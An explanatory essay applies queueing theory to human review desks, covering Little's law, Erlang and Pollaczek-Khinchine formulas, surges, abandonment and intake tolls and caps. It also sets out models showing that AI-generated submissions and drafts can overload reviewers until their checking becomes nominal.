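# Human review as a queue: throughput limits, backlogs and automatic decisions

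## What a review queue is

A review queue is a set of items waiting for a person's decision, together with the people who decide them. Insurance claims, court appeals, patent applications, changes to a program's code and posts that users have reported all pass through such queues. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, began with Agner Krarup Erlang's models of incoming calls at the Copenhagen telephone exchange, and most of it also applies to people reading files. It applies less easily when reviewers fall behind, because they can read faster and less carefully, and their organisation can let cases through or refuse them without anyone having looked. Generative AI makes both more likely, because it produces text much faster than people can check it. The question is when an overloaded queue leads its operator to approve cases automatically, to deny them automatically, or to do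 neither.

### A desk with ten reviewers

At a hypothetical claims desk, ten reviewers each need ten minutes per case. The service rate, μ, is the average number of cases one reviewer can finish in an hour. Here it is six, so the desk's capacity is 60 cases an hour. The arrival rate, λ, is the average number of cases that come in per hour.

Utilization, ρ, is the rate at which work arrives divided by the rate at which the reviewers can do it. If they can decide 60 cases an hour and 48 arrive, ρ is 48/60, or 0.8, and each reviewer has an average of twelve minutes of slack per hour. If 75 arrive each hour, ρ is 1.25, and 120 cases are left over after an eight-hour day. Those cases join the backlog, which is all the cases that have arrived but are still undecided.

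If a desk can review 60 cases an hour and an average of 60 arrive, irregular arrivals will still create a backlog. Reviewers run out of cases in quiet periods and can't recover the idle time, while surplus cases from busy periods stay in the queue. At a utilization of 1 or above, the backlog therefore grows without limit unless some cases leave undecided. Delay rises steeply well before utilization reaches 1.

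A surge is a period when arrivals temporarily exceed capacity. Rework is work that returns to reviewers because an earlier decision or output was wrong or contested, and it takes up their time like any other case. At many desks, software also estimates the risk in each case, and people review only the cases above a review threshold.

The default outcome is what happens to a case that no person has examined in time. Automatic approval lets the case through, and automatic denial refuses it. The default may be a written rule, such as paying any claim still open after thirty days. Often it is unwritten, and the existing situation continues. For example, a reported post stays visible until a moderator removes it, and a refused benefit stays refused until somebody hears the appeal. Nominal review, in which a person formally signs the decision without enough time or information to change it, is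 harder to spot from outside.

### Little's law

One simple relation ties the backlog to the delay. Little (1961), in *A Proof for the Queuing Formula*, showed that

L = λ × W,

where L is the average number of items in the system, λ the arrival rate and W the average time an item spends there. Suppose that the desk's backlog has averaged 240 cases over some period while the reviewers decided 60 an hour and about as many came in. Then the average wait was 240/60, or four working hours. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, do the same sum for a student's inbox: 150 unanswered messages and 50 new ones a day mean three days to a reply.

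A single day's work illustrates why the law holds. Suppose 480 cases come in overnight and no more arrive. The ten reviewers clear them in eight hours, so the backlog falls evenly from 480 to zero and averages 240. The first cases are finished within ten minutes and the last after eight hours, so the average wait is about four hours, and the total wait across all cases is about 1,920 hours. Dividing that total by the length of the day gives the average backlog, 240, and dividing it by the number of cases gives the average wait, four hours. If A is the total wait, T the length of the day and N the number of cases, then the average backlog is L = A/T, the number of cases per hour is λ = N/T and the average wait is W = A/N, so L = λW.

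Little's original proof assumed that the statistical properties of the process stay constant over time. Little (2011) proved in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* that the relation is also exact over any finite period that starts and ends with an empty system, however unevenly cases arrive. The relation holds for any number of reviewers and any order of cases, including newest first, although that order would leave some people waiting minutes and others months.

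The law relates three measurable averages, but it doesn't predict how the backlog will respond to more arrivals. It also covers every item that leaves the queue, whether or not a person decided it. A short average wait in an agency's statistics is therefore not evidence that its reviewers are keeping up. A desk that receives 75 cases an hour, decides 60 and closes the other 15 unread can also report a short average wait.

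### Two ways AI loads the desk

An organisation's AI systems may produce work that needs a person's approval. A coding assistant writes changes that an engineer must accept, a drafting tool prepares claim decisions for signature, and a classifier flags posts for a moderator. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, sketch a software team whose first quarterly report after adopting a coding assistant looks excellent, with more code and more finished tickets. Six months later, the bottleneck has moved from writing code to checking it: review queues are longer, and senior engineers spend more of their time reading and repairing code. Bartolucci and Vivo measure capacity in hours of attention from the few people who can judge the output. This seems right, because a company with a hundred engineers may have only ten who can do that.

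The organisation can usually slow this inflow. If its software drafts 200 decisions an hour for ten reviewers, a manager can set it to draft 50. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on limiting what enters review, gives the example of a fixed medical staff using AI for diagnosis. The hospital controls the caseload there, so better supervision may keep pace with it. A platform has only partial control over the number of flagged posts, since it chooses how sensitive its classifier is but not how much its users post.

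The other load comes from outside. AI has made it easy for anyone to file a claim, an appeal, a paper or a complaint, and the receiving organisation can't reduce the number that arrive. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions where demand on a public service surged and an official or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. In almost all of them, a language model wrote the text and a person did the rest by hand. The cases are good evidence that AI can add to a queue in this way. As Schmitz and colleagues point out, they can't show how much of any particular rise AI caused, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT.

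The effort of writing used to hold such filings down. Schmitz and colleagues give the usual explanation, taken from economists' work on benefit claims, that people file when they expect the gain to outweigh the effort. Suppose an objection to a tax valuation would save its author £200 and succeeds one time in ten, so that it is worth £20 on average. If writing it takes an evening that she values at £40, she doesn't file. If a chatbot drafts it in five minutes, she does, even if her chance of winning hasn't changed. Schmitz and colleagues report something similar in German social courts, where claimants now contest refusals more often but nothing indicates that they win more often.

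Receiving organisations did not have to enforce this limit, and they came to rely on it without necessarily noticing. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), from the British civic-technology charity mySociety, describes public services as having been "rationed through friction". *When AI floods government services* (2026), from the Dutch research institute TNO, adds that governments plan for an expected level of use, and that many people never claim what they are entitled to. The barrier was particularly high in courts. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who bring US federal civil cases without a lawyer, notes that they must produce documents that are hard to draft without professional training.

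This barrier filtered for time, schooling and money, not merit. Schmitz and colleagues cite research showing that friction disproportionately deters poorer and less digitally literate people. Tomlinson and Meers (2026) argue similarly in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?* that rising court case numbers can be a sign of better access to justice, though a rapid rise can also bring backlogs and worse decisions. The new arrivals include both junk and valid claims that people used not to make, and reviewers have to read them to tell them apart.

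Reviewers did get some information from the effort behind a submission, though. *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, Narayanan's catalogue of 50 kinds of submission that AI has made easy to produce, gives the most prominence to a 2025 study by Cui, Dias and Ye of five million cover letters on a freelancing site. Applicants who used AI got more callbacks. But the correlation between how closely a letter fitted the job and whether the employer called back fell by 51%, and employers turned to work histories instead. Reviewers can no longer sort a pile quickly by the care that went into each letter.

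The items may also get longer. Naito compares a patent application with three claims and a ten-page specification to one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references. Both count as one arrival. If the average case on the ten-reviewer desk comes to need fifteen minutes instead of ten, the service rate drops to four an hour per reviewer and the desk's capacity to 40 an hour, even if arrivals don't rise. Growth in complexity may be a more common problem than growth in number. Schmitz and colleagues classed 76 of their 84 cases as growth in the complexity of requests and 50 as growth in their number, with 42 in both groups, although officials probably recognise AI more easily in a strange text than in a rising count. *The cost of AI Over-Gloss* (2026), a short essay on academic writing, argues that AI removes the effort of producing text but not the effort of reading it.

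### Five ways out

When more work arrives than the reviewers can do, the possibilities are limited, and simple bookkeeping shows why. In any hour,

growth of the backlog = arrivals − decisions − cases that leave undecided,

and the number of decisions is the number of reviewers times 60, divided by the minutes each case takes. An operator can change one of these quantities or several of them, but there is nothing else to change. With 75 arrivals an hour, the desk's options, each taken alone, look like this:

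| Way out | What it means for the desk |
|---|---|
| More capacity | Thirteen reviewers instead of ten |
| Fewer arrivals | The operator deters or turns away 15 cases an hour |
| Longer waits | The backlog grows by 120 cases a day, which adds two working hours to the wait every day |
| Less time per item | Eight minutes a case instead of ten |
| A default outcome | One case in five gets its result with nobody having looked |

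More capacity can mean more reviewers, or tools that let a reviewer understand a case equally well in less time. Naito is pessimistic about adding capacity because, if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes steady growth, and Naito describes the model as uncalibrated. If easier drafting makes filings jump once and then level off, hiring could be enough.

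Reducing arrivals is quicker. *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* describes how the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many were AI-generated. It later reopened. Governments made submitting harder in 14 of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, and Japanese authorities even blocked comments by IP address. Fees and caps bring back the old barrier to submitting and its unfairness, and they do little about longer submissions.

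Waits can grow longer without anyone deciding that they should, which is probably why longer waits so often come first. They only postpone the problem, and they can make it worse. Little describes a load test on a computer server in which response times rose slowly at first and then sharply, until at about 18 requests a second the server dropped any further requests. He attributes this to the work of keeping track of a long queue, which used up capacity needed to serve it. He sees the same effect in factories, where somebody has to record, store and move the waiting goods. An office whose staff spend their mornings answering questions about late cases seems to be in a similar position.

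Spending less time on each item can be a deliberate choice. According to mySociety, the British Academy selects partly at random among applications above a scoring cutoff, so no one has to rank applications of nearly equal merit. I would guess that reviewers more often spend less time on each item without any policy telling them to.

Reviewers under pressure spend less time on each case, and in the extreme their review is only nominal. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have human overseers who can detect and address anomalies. Naito observes that such rules presuppose that reviewers have the capacity to scrutinise what they approve. Signing every case satisfies the form of the rule whether the reviewer spends ten minutes or ten seconds on each.

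Default outcomes cover all the cases that the other four do not. They include cases that an AI system settles by itself, however accurate it is, because no person examines them. Waiting can also act as a default, and its effect depends on what applies while the case is open. A claimant who waits a year for an appeal against a refusal is in effect denied for that year, while a harmful post that waits a year for a moderator is in effect approved.

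### What different evidence can show

Queueing formulas give the wait for particular arrival and service rates. They normally treat the time per case as fixed, but a hurried reviewer spends less time on each case. Models of a reviewer's choices let that time vary. They can show that checking less is a reasonable response to a long queue, but the size of the effect depends on the costs the modeller assumes.

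Laboratory experiments can show whether a visible queue of work, with everything else equal, makes people faster, less accurate or more inclined to say yes, but the stakes are usually small and the sessions short. Natural experiments in patent offices, courts and banks involve professionals and real consequences. They are convincing to the extent that the workload changed for reasons unrelated to the merits of the cases, and an effect in one institution may not hold in another with different penalties for error.

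Counts of filings and reviews are evidence about arrivals and capacity, though a rising count alone can't establish that AI caused the rise. Documented breakdowns, such as content moderation in 2020 or appeals systems that fell years behind, best show which default took over after other ways of relieving the queue had failed. But people document these cases because they went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often overloaded queues break down like this.

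## How delay, backlogs and surges follow from load

Queueing formulas turn a few measurable quantities into an expected wait, provided that those quantities stay the same for long enough.

### One reviewer, then ten

Suppose that cases reach a single reviewer at random, independently of one another, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most cases take less than the average and a few take several times as long. Queueing theorists call this an M/M/1 queue. The average time from a case's arrival to its decision is

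W = 1/(μ − λ).

A reviewer who can finish six cases an hour and receives 4.8 takes 1/(6 − 4.8) hours, or 50 minutes, to return a case. Ten of those minutes are the review itself. With 5.4 arrivals an hour, returning a case takes 100 minutes, and with 5.7 it takes 200.

The formula for W comes from counting how often the queue grows and shrinks. Over a long period it grows from n cases to n + 1 as often as it shrinks from n + 1 to n. If p(n) is the share of time with n cases at the desk, then λp(n) = μp(n + 1), so each share is ρ times the one before it. The average number of cases is therefore ρ/(1 − ρ), and by Little's law, dividing this by λ gives W. The average is four cases at 80% utilization and nine at 90%. As marimo's *Queue Nonlinearity* notes, going from 80% to 90% adds more to the queue than going from zero to 80%.

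When ten reviewers share one pile, the calculation needs the offered load, R = λ/μ, which is the number of reviewers the work would keep busy if it arrived perfectly evenly. At 48 arrivals an hour R is 8. Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, give the standard result, known as Erlang C, for the probability that a new case finds all s reviewers busy:

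C = A / (A + (1 − ρ)B),

where A = Rˢ/s! and B is the sum of Rᵏ/k! for k from 0 to s − 1. The mean wait before review begins is then

Wq = C/(sμ − λ).

The denominator is the desk's spare capacity. At 48 arrivals an hour, C is 0.41 and the desk could handle 12 more cases an hour, so the mean wait is 0.41/12 hours, or about two minutes.

| Utilization | Arrivals per hour at the ten-reviewer desk | Share of cases that wait | Mean wait, ten reviewers with one pile | Mean wait, one reviewer alone |
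|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48 | 41% | 2.0 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 54 | 67% | 6.7 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 95% | 57 | 83% | 16.5 minutes | 190 minutes |
| 99% | 59.4 | 96% | 96 minutes | 16.5 hours |

When utilization rises from 80% to 95%, arrivals increase by less than a fifth, but the wait grows eightfold. Spare capacity falls from 12 cases an hour to three, which alone would quadruple the wait, and the chance of having to wait doubles. The desk can clear a backlog only with its spare capacity. If a busy morning leaves 12 extra cases, clearing them takes an hour at 80% utilization and four hours at 95%. By then, another busy spell may well have started.

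### Rare long cases

Both results assume an exponential spread of review times. For a single reviewer, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula works with any spread. Bartolucci and Vivo write it as a product of three factors:

Wq = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × τ.

Here τ is the average review time, and c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average. The congestion factor, ρ/(1 − ρ), is 4 at 80% utilization and 19 at 95%. The variability factor, (1 + c²)/2, is one half if every case takes equally long and 1 if review times are exponentially distributed, and it has no upper limit. The wait is also proportional to τ, so ten-minute reviews cause longer waits than one-minute reviews at the same utilization.

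The variability factor comes from the time left on the review in progress when a new case arrives. A new case waits for any review in progress to finish, and then for all the cases ahead of it to be reviewed. By Little's law, an average of λWq cases are ahead, and they take λτWq, or ρWq, to review. If r is the average time left on a review in progress, then Wq = ρr + ρWq, which gives Wq = ρr/(1 − ρ). Here r equals τ(1 + c²)/2. This is more than half the average review time whenever reviews vary in length, because the longer a review takes, the more likely a new case is to arrive during it.

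Suppose a reviewer receives 4.8 cases an hour. If every case takes exactly ten minutes, the mean wait is 20 minutes. If instead 19 cases in 20 take five minutes and the other takes 85, the average handling time falls to nine minutes and utilization falls from 80% to 72%, but the mean wait rises to 55 minutes. An office that reports only its average handling time would record this change as an improvement. The wait rises because the 85-minute cases occupy nearly half of the reviewer's working time, so many of the five-minute cases have to wait behind one.

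Irregular arrivals also lengthen waits. Kingman's approximation, which Bartolucci and Vivo use for bursty traffic, replaces the 1 in the variability factor with the corresponding measure for the gaps between arrivals. Suppose that measure rises from 1 to 4 because people submit AI-drafted filings in batches, while the number of cases per hour stays the same. For a reviewer at 80% utilization with exponential review times, the mean wait per case then rises from 40 minutes to 100.

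### A surge and a lasting overload

Suppose that 90 cases an hour reach the ten-reviewer desk for eight hours. The reviewers decide 60 an hour, so 240 cases are waiting at the end. A case that arrives at that moment waits four hours if the reviewers take cases in order of arrival. The desk can clear the backlog only with spare capacity, so how long the backlog lasts depends on the normal arrival rate.

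| Normal arrivals per hour | Spare capacity per hour | Working hours to clear 240 cases | Cases delayed in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 12 | 20 | 1,680 |
| 54 | 6 | 40 | 2,880 |
| 57 | 3 | 80 | 5,280 |

After the same eight-hour surge, one desk needs two and a half working days to clear its backlog and another needs ten. The last column counts every case that arrives before the backlog is gone, including the 720 that arrive during the surge. At the busiest desk, nearly nine in ten of the delayed cases arrive after the surge is over. The average wait is about two hours in every row, because the backlog rises to 240 and falls at a steady pace. The desks therefore differ in how many cases are delayed. This arithmetic ignores random variation, which would lengthen the recovery somewhat, especially at 57 cases an hour.

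With a permanent 66 arrivals an hour, the backlog grows by six cases an hour, or 48 in an eight-hour day, and reaches 240 after five days. At that point, a manager who sees only the backlog can't tell whether it came from this steady load or from a surge of 90 an hour. Under the steady load, however, the backlog keeps growing, and after 250 working days it is 12,000 cases and the wait is 25 working days. Overtime would have cleared the backlog from a surge, but here even an eleventh reviewer only raises capacity to 66, which leaves utilization at exactly 100% and the backlog still growing, though more slowly. With twelve reviewers, utilization is 92% and the backlog can start to shrink.

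A surge and a steady overload call for different responses, and a temporary default outcome is easier to defend for a surge. After a one-day surge, an operator would have to approve or refuse 240 cases unread only once, but if cases kept arriving at 66 an hour, the operator would have to do so every week.

### Large desks and small ones

Some slack is necessary, and there is a rule for how much. Garnett, Mandelbaum and Reiman (2002), in *Designing a Call Center with Impatient Customers*, state it as

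N = R + β√R,

where N is the number of staff and β reflects how rarely the operator wants anyone to wait. The square root comes from chance variation. If a free reviewer were always available, the number busy at any moment would vary around R with a standard deviation of √R.

With β set to 1, an offered load of 9 requires 12 reviewers, who are busy 75% of the time, and an offered load of 900 requires 930, who are busy 97% of the time. The large desk has shorter waits even though its reviewers are busier. About a quarter of cases have to wait at each desk, but the mean wait is 53 seconds at the small desk and less than five seconds at the large one. A hundred specialist desks with a load of 9 each would need 1,200 reviewers, 270 more than a single pooled desk, because one specialist can be idle while another has cases waiting.

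The mathematics behind the rule describes what happens as a desk grows. As van Leeuwaarden and colleagues explain, Halfin and Whitt proved that the chance of waiting stays strictly between 0 and 1 only if slack grows in proportion to √R. If slack grows more slowly than that, nearly everyone at a large desk waits, and if it grows faster, almost no one does. *The restricted Erlang-R Queue* (2016), on service systems with returning customers, describes such approximations as sharp even for small systems. For twelve reviewers and a load of 9, the limiting formula gives a 22% chance of waiting and the exact one gives 27%, which is close enough for planning.

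So marimo's advice to stay below 80 to 85% utilization where delay matters is sensible for one reviewer but would waste much of a large desk's time. Pooling has two drawbacks for review work, though. It requires interchangeable reviewers, and an examiner of polymer patents can't take over a software application. It also averages out only fluctuations that are independent of one another. If a new drafting tool leads everyone to file 5% more, the load on the large desk rises from 900 to 945, which is more than its 930 reviewers can handle. The small desk's load rises from 9 to 9.45, and its utilization is still only 79%. *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017), a thesis on staffing rules, devotes a chapter to adapting the square-root rule for demand that is more volatile than planners expected. AI seems more likely to shift demand for everyone at once, and such shifts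 remove much of the case for running a pooled desk near capacity.

### Who waits and who gives up

An operator who can't add capacity can still choose the order of cases. If urgent cases go first, they wait very little even when reviewers are overloaded. If 16 of the 66 hourly arrivals are urgent, reviewers take those first and have time for 44 of the other 50, so the whole shortfall of six an hour falls on non-urgent cases. Their wait grows by about 65 minutes a day, compared with 48 if all cases shared the delay.

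Reviewing cases in a different order doesn't add capacity. If urgent and ordinary cases take equally long to review, putting urgent ones first changes neither the size of the backlog nor the average wait. Taking short cases first reduces the average wait, since a five-minute case no longer waits behind an 85-minute one, but the long cases may then wait indefinitely. Under permanent overload, a priority rule leaves some of the lowest-ranked cases to the default outcome. If software ranks cases by risk, those are the cases it scored as safest.

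People also leave queues. Garnett and colleagues add this to the Erlang model by giving each caller a random amount of patience, after which the caller hangs up. The backlog then stays finite at any load. In their example, 50 agents receive 48 one-minute calls a minute, and callers are willing to wait two minutes on average. The average wait would be 20.8 seconds if nobody hung up, but it is 3.6 seconds when 3.1% of callers do. Cutting arrivals by 3% with no hang-ups would reduce the wait only to about nine seconds. Hang-ups shorten the wait more because they happen when the queue is long.

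At a permanently overloaded desk, the share of people who give up waiting is close to the share of arrivals beyond the reviewers' capacity. If 66 cases arrive an hour and reviewers can decide 60, that share is 6/66, or 9%. Whitt (2004), in *Efficiency-Driven Heavy-Traffic Approximations for Many-Server Queues with Abandonments*, checked this approximation for 100 agents at the same utilization of 1.1 and found an exact figure of 10%, compared with the approximation's 9%. He also showed that the approximation holds for a small desk if people are willing to wait a long time relative to how long a case takes.

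Patience therefore makes little difference to how many claimants give up. If claimants at the desk give up after 30 working days on average, the backlog settles at about 1,440 cases and the average wait is nearly three working days. If they give up after 60 working days instead, the backlog and the wait double, but six people an hour still leave.

A claimant who gives up on an appeal is in effect denied without a decision, and the agency may record the case as withdrawn or not record it at all. Garnett and colleagues warn that measuring service only for people who reach an agent makes it look better than it is. An agency that publishes waiting times only for decided appeals creates the same problem. In content moderation, giving up on a report in effect approves the reported content.

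The call-centre models may overstate how much abandonment relieves a queue, though. In these models, people who hang up don't call back, but a claimant can file again, and AI has made that easy. The models also treat patience as random. In a benefits queue it probably depends on money and stamina, so the people who drop out don't necessarily have weaker cases.

### Tolls and intake caps

An operator can also try to keep cases from joining the queue. Naor (1969), in *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*, considered a single server where each arrival sees the queue and decides whether to join. Everyone places the same value on being served and on an hour of their time. People join whenever they expect to gain from it, ignoring the delay they cause for later arrivals, so the queue grows longer than is best for everyone as a group.

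Suppose a decision is worth £50 to an applicant, each ten-minute review she waits through costs her £5, and arrivals equal capacity. Applicants then keep joining until there are ten cases at the desk, including the one under review. By Naor's calculation, the applicants' combined gain is greatest with a limit of four cases, at £30 every ten minutes, against about £20 when applicants decide for themselves whether to join. Naor points out that the operator can achieve this equally well by announcing the limit or by charging a fee of £25 to £30, at which a fifth case isn't worth submitting.

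In this model, the arrival rate doesn't affect an applicant's own decision, but it does affect the queue limit that would serve applicants best. That limit would be five with arrivals at half of capacity and two with arrivals at twice capacity. When AI drafting brings in more applicants, it therefore widens the gap between the queue they form and the best limit.

An agency that keeps the fees will set them too high. In the £50 example, it earns most by charging £40 and letting only two cases in. The queue is shortest under a revenue-maximising operator, longer at the social optimum, and longest when people choose for themselves. *Distributionally Robust Observable Strategic Queues* (2022) calls this ordering Naor's most important result.

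Naor's assumptions suit a commercial service such as a car wash better than an appeals office. In his model, a person who doesn't join the queue neither gains nor loses, but an appellant whom the office turns away is left with the refusal. His social optimum also treats a pound as worth the same to everyone, which leaves out the unfairness of fees. According to *A Characterization of Universally Optimal Queueing Regimes* (2024), the total gain in Naor's model is the same whether the operator turns away the newcomer or removes someone already waiting. This is because the model treats all cases as equally valuable, so it can justify a limit on the length of a queue but can't help an office choose whom to exclude.

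Naito proposes a cap on the hours that reviewers spend, and proves that review time then can't exceed the cap, whatever arrives. For the ten-reviewer desk, the cap might be 80 hours a day. Reviewers work through submissions at the required depth, and anything unfinished at the end of the day carries over. The cap holds even if the office badly underestimates how much work a submission needs, because heavier submissions only reduce the number of decisions made that day.

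The cap alone doesn't guarantee a bounded backlog. If admitted submissions need 88 hours of review a day, as 66 ordinary cases an hour do, the backlog grows by eight hours of work a day. Naito shows that the backlog stays bounded if the admitted work, over any stretch of days, exceeds what the cap allows by no more than a fixed amount, and that it grows without limit if the admitted work exceeds the cap on average. The office therefore has to restrict admission as well. If demand starts at capacity and grows by 30% a year, the office can admit 77% of submissions after one year, 27% after five and 7% after ten.

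Naito suggests limiting the number of submissions per verified person, which rations admission without anyone having to read the submissions. Because a limit would encourage people to put more into each submission, unusually long or complex ones would carry an extra burden. In the example, the burden is a wait at an office that checks identity, lasting up to sixteen hours for a very complex submission. This would stop mass filing of low-value claims but not valuable ones. If a filing is worth 10,000 and has twice the normal complexity, and someone can be hired to wait for 30 an hour, the base wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter it. Naito doesn't recommend the waiting scheme as it stands, and offers it only as proof that the requirements are compatible.

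Naito argues that a right to submit isn't a right to immediate processing, and would protect the legal date of every filing. This is reasonable for patents, where the date decides priority. It helps someone who needs a benefit payment this month much less, because an intake cap has the same effect as an automatic denial for as long as it keeps her application out.

### When arrivals keep growing

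The formulas for one reviewer and for ten describe a steady state, the long-run average of a desk whose arrival and service rates don't change. They don't predict waits while a desk recovers from a surge. In the earlier example, the steady-state wait at 57 arrivals an hour is 16.5 minutes, but people wait about two hours on average during the ten working days the desk takes to recover.

Steady growth causes a different error. Suppose arrivals grow by 30% a year. As they approach the desk's capacity of 60 an hour, the steady-state wait goes to infinity, but the real backlog is still modest when they reach 60 because it has had little time to build up. From then on, there is no steady state unless people give up or the operator limits the queue, so the backlog has to be calculated as the running total of arrivals minus decisions. A year later, after 2,000 working hours, arrivals have reached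 78 an hour, and the desk has a backlog of about 17,000 cases and a wait of seven weeks. A planner who relies on the steady-state formula would expect extreme waits too early and then have no estimate of how large the backlog will become.

The date when load reaches capacity is easier to work out. A desk at 80% utilization whose load grows by 30% a year reaches capacity after about ten months. Under the condition in Naito's proposition on growing load, hiring one more reviewer each year delays this by less than six months. Slower growth helps more. At 10% a year, the desk reaches capacity after two years and four months without hiring anyone. These dates assume steady compound growth and reviewers who don't work faster as the backlog grows.

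## Why overloaded reviewers check less, in theory

A reviewer can choose how long to look at a case, but every extra minute delays the cases behind it. Several mathematical models calculate how much time to spend checking each case, taking that delay into account. In most of them, the best checking time per case falls as the queue grows, even for a reviewer who never gets tired or careless.

### One more check

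A triage nurse has to decide whether to order another test for a patient. The test would probably improve the diagnosis, but it would make everyone else wait longer (*Diagnostic Accuracy in Congested Environments*).

Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, turned this into a queueing model. An agent sorts each customer into one of two types. She runs imperfect tests one after another, updates her belief about the customer's type after each result, and can stop at any time. Her best policy is to keep testing while her belief stays inside an interval and to decide once it leaves. The interval narrows as the queue grows. Under some further conditions, it also narrows with each test she has already run.

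Suppose each check a claims reviewer makes gives the right answer 80% of the time, a wrong decision in either direction costs £100, and a check costs £1 for every case it holds up. If each check holds up five cases, she should keep checking while she thinks the chance that the claim is invalid is between about 14% and 86%. If it holds up 20, that range narrows to 40% to 60%. At 30 or more she shouldn't check at all, because a check is worth at most £30. It is worth that much when she has no idea either way, since a check then reduces her expected loss from £50 to £20.

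When the queue is long enough, a reviewer should sometimes decide against her own test results. Suppose one claim in ten is invalid and she runs a check while the desk is quiet. The check flags the claim, which raises the chance that it is invalid to 31%. If the desk is still quiet, she should check again. If 20 cases have arrived in the meantime, 31% is outside the interval in which she should keep checking, and she should pay the claim even though her only check flagged it.

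The best interval depends on the base rate, or how common each type is, only when there is a queue. Alizamir and colleagues find that the interval is then narrowest when the base rate alone would leave the agent nearly indifferent between the two decisions. A likely reason is that the waiting cases also need a lot of checking, so spending longer on the current case does more harm.

Extra staff may not shorten the queue if the depth of checking can change. Wang, Debo and colleagues (2010), in *Design and Analysis of Diagnostic Service Centers*, modelled telephone lines that advise patients on their symptoms. Patients decide whether to call based on the accuracy and wait they expect. In the model, adding capacity can increase congestion, presumably because better advice attracts more callers.

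These are rules for what a decision-maker should do, but in a laboratory test reported in *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, people stopped checking too early when the queue was short and too late when it was long.

### Which drafts are worth checking

Bartolucci and Vivo apply the same trade-off to a person who checks AI drafts, and they get a formula for how much time each draft deserves. It uses five quantities:

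- π is the reviewer's estimate, after a first glance, of the probability that the draft contains an error.
- r is the number of hours she then spends checking it.
- κ is her skill at checking. After r hours, the remaining risk is πe^(−κr), so the first minutes remove the most risk.
- K is the loss if an error escapes.
- θ is the cost of an hour of her time, including the delay to everything else in the queue.

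She chooses r to minimise the total cost,

θr + Kπe^(−κr).

Checking for slightly longer costs θ per hour and reduces the expected loss by κKπe^(−κr) per hour. That saving shrinks as she goes on, so she should stop when the two are equal, at θ = κKπe^(−κr). Solving for r gives

r* = (1/κ) log(κKπ/θ),

where log is the natural logarithm. If κKπ is less than θ, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and she should pass the draft without checking it. The review threshold is therefore

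π* = θ/(κK).

If κ = 2 and K = 10, increasing θ from 1 to 4 raises the threshold from 5% to 20% and cuts the review time for a draft with a 30% risk from 0.90 hours to 0.20 hours.

| Estimated risk | Checking time, θ = 1 | Checking time, θ = 4 | Risk left, θ = 1 | Risk left, θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | none | none | 3% | 3% |
| 10% | 21 minutes | none | 5% | 10% |
| 30% | 54 minutes | 12 minutes | 5% | 20% |
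| 90% | 87 minutes | 45 minutes | 5% | 20% |

Every draft that still gets some checking gets 42 minutes less, which is most of the original checking time for a draft with a 30% risk and about half for one with a 90% risk. Further checking stops being worthwhile once the remaining risk falls to the threshold, so every checked draft is left with that risk. At the higher value of time, a reviewer who follows the rule exactly will therefore sign checked drafts that each have a one-in-five chance of containing an error.

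The thresholds also depend on how much of the risk checking can remove. If half of the risk comes from errors that checking can't reveal, an hour of checking saves half as much, and both thresholds double, to 10% and 40%. Plausible-looking mistakes in AI text could have this effect.

The threshold depends on K as much as on θ. Suppose an escaped error does 10 units of damage, of which the operator bears only 2.5 and customers bear the rest. An operator that counts only its own losses will set the threshold at 20% even when θ is 1. An outsider who saw only which drafts the reviewers skipped couldn't tell this operator from one with overloaded reviewers.

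### When riskier drafts arrive

Reviewer time has a cost because spending it on one draft delays the others in the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo define θ as the extra waiting cost across the whole queue when the average draft takes slightly more human time. Under their waiting-time formula, θ is inversely proportional to the square of the desk's spare capacity, other things being equal. If longer cases push utilization from 80% to 90%, spare capacity halves and θ quadruples, as in the table.

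But the amount of checking also affects how congested the desk is. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore look for a fixed point, a value of θ at which reviewers who face this cost do just enough checking to produce the congestion that results in the same cost.

They calculate the fixed point for two workloads, with κ = 2 and K = 2. Drafts arrive at the same rate in both, and a given warning sign indicates the same risk, but more of the drafts in the second workload have strong warning signs. The fixed point rises from 0.426 in the first workload to 1.316 in the second, and the review threshold rises from 0.106 to 0.329. The effort rule therefore gives a draft with a 30% risk about half an hour of checking in the first workload and none in the second.

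Reviewers scrutinize that draft less because of the other drafts in the queue. Risky drafts take longer to check and cause more rework, so the average human time per draft rises from 0.67 hours to 0.83. Utilization rises from 50% to 62%, and the average wait more than doubles, from 0.75 hours to 1.76. A manager who tracked only total hours would see reviewers working harder and might not notice that they had stopped checking drafts with a 30% risk.

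More arrivals can raise the threshold in the same way, and Bartolucci and Vivo argue that volume and risk often rise together, for example at the end of a financial quarter or during peak hours in customer service. This is a plausible assumption about workplaces, but it doesn't follow from the formula. They also caution that θ doesn't have to rise with load. Skipping a check saves time now but causes rework later, so the net effect on congestion depends on how much time is saved and how much rework follows.

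The equation can also have several solutions. Bartolucci and Vivo report the smallest stable one, which a lightly loaded desk would reach. The larger solutions describe a desk with the same staff and incoming work but more congestion and a higher threshold. If such states exist in practice, a desk might stay in one after the surge that caused it had passed, but the model can't show this because it doesn't describe how a desk changes over time. The parameter values are illustrative, not fitted to a real desk.

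Psychologists have long observed that people who supervise automated systems become more complacent when their workload is heavy. Bartolucci and Vivo derive a similar pattern for reviewers who have no such bias and weigh every trade-off correctly. So training reviewers to be more vigilant wouldn't remove the effect unless it also made them faster at finding errors.

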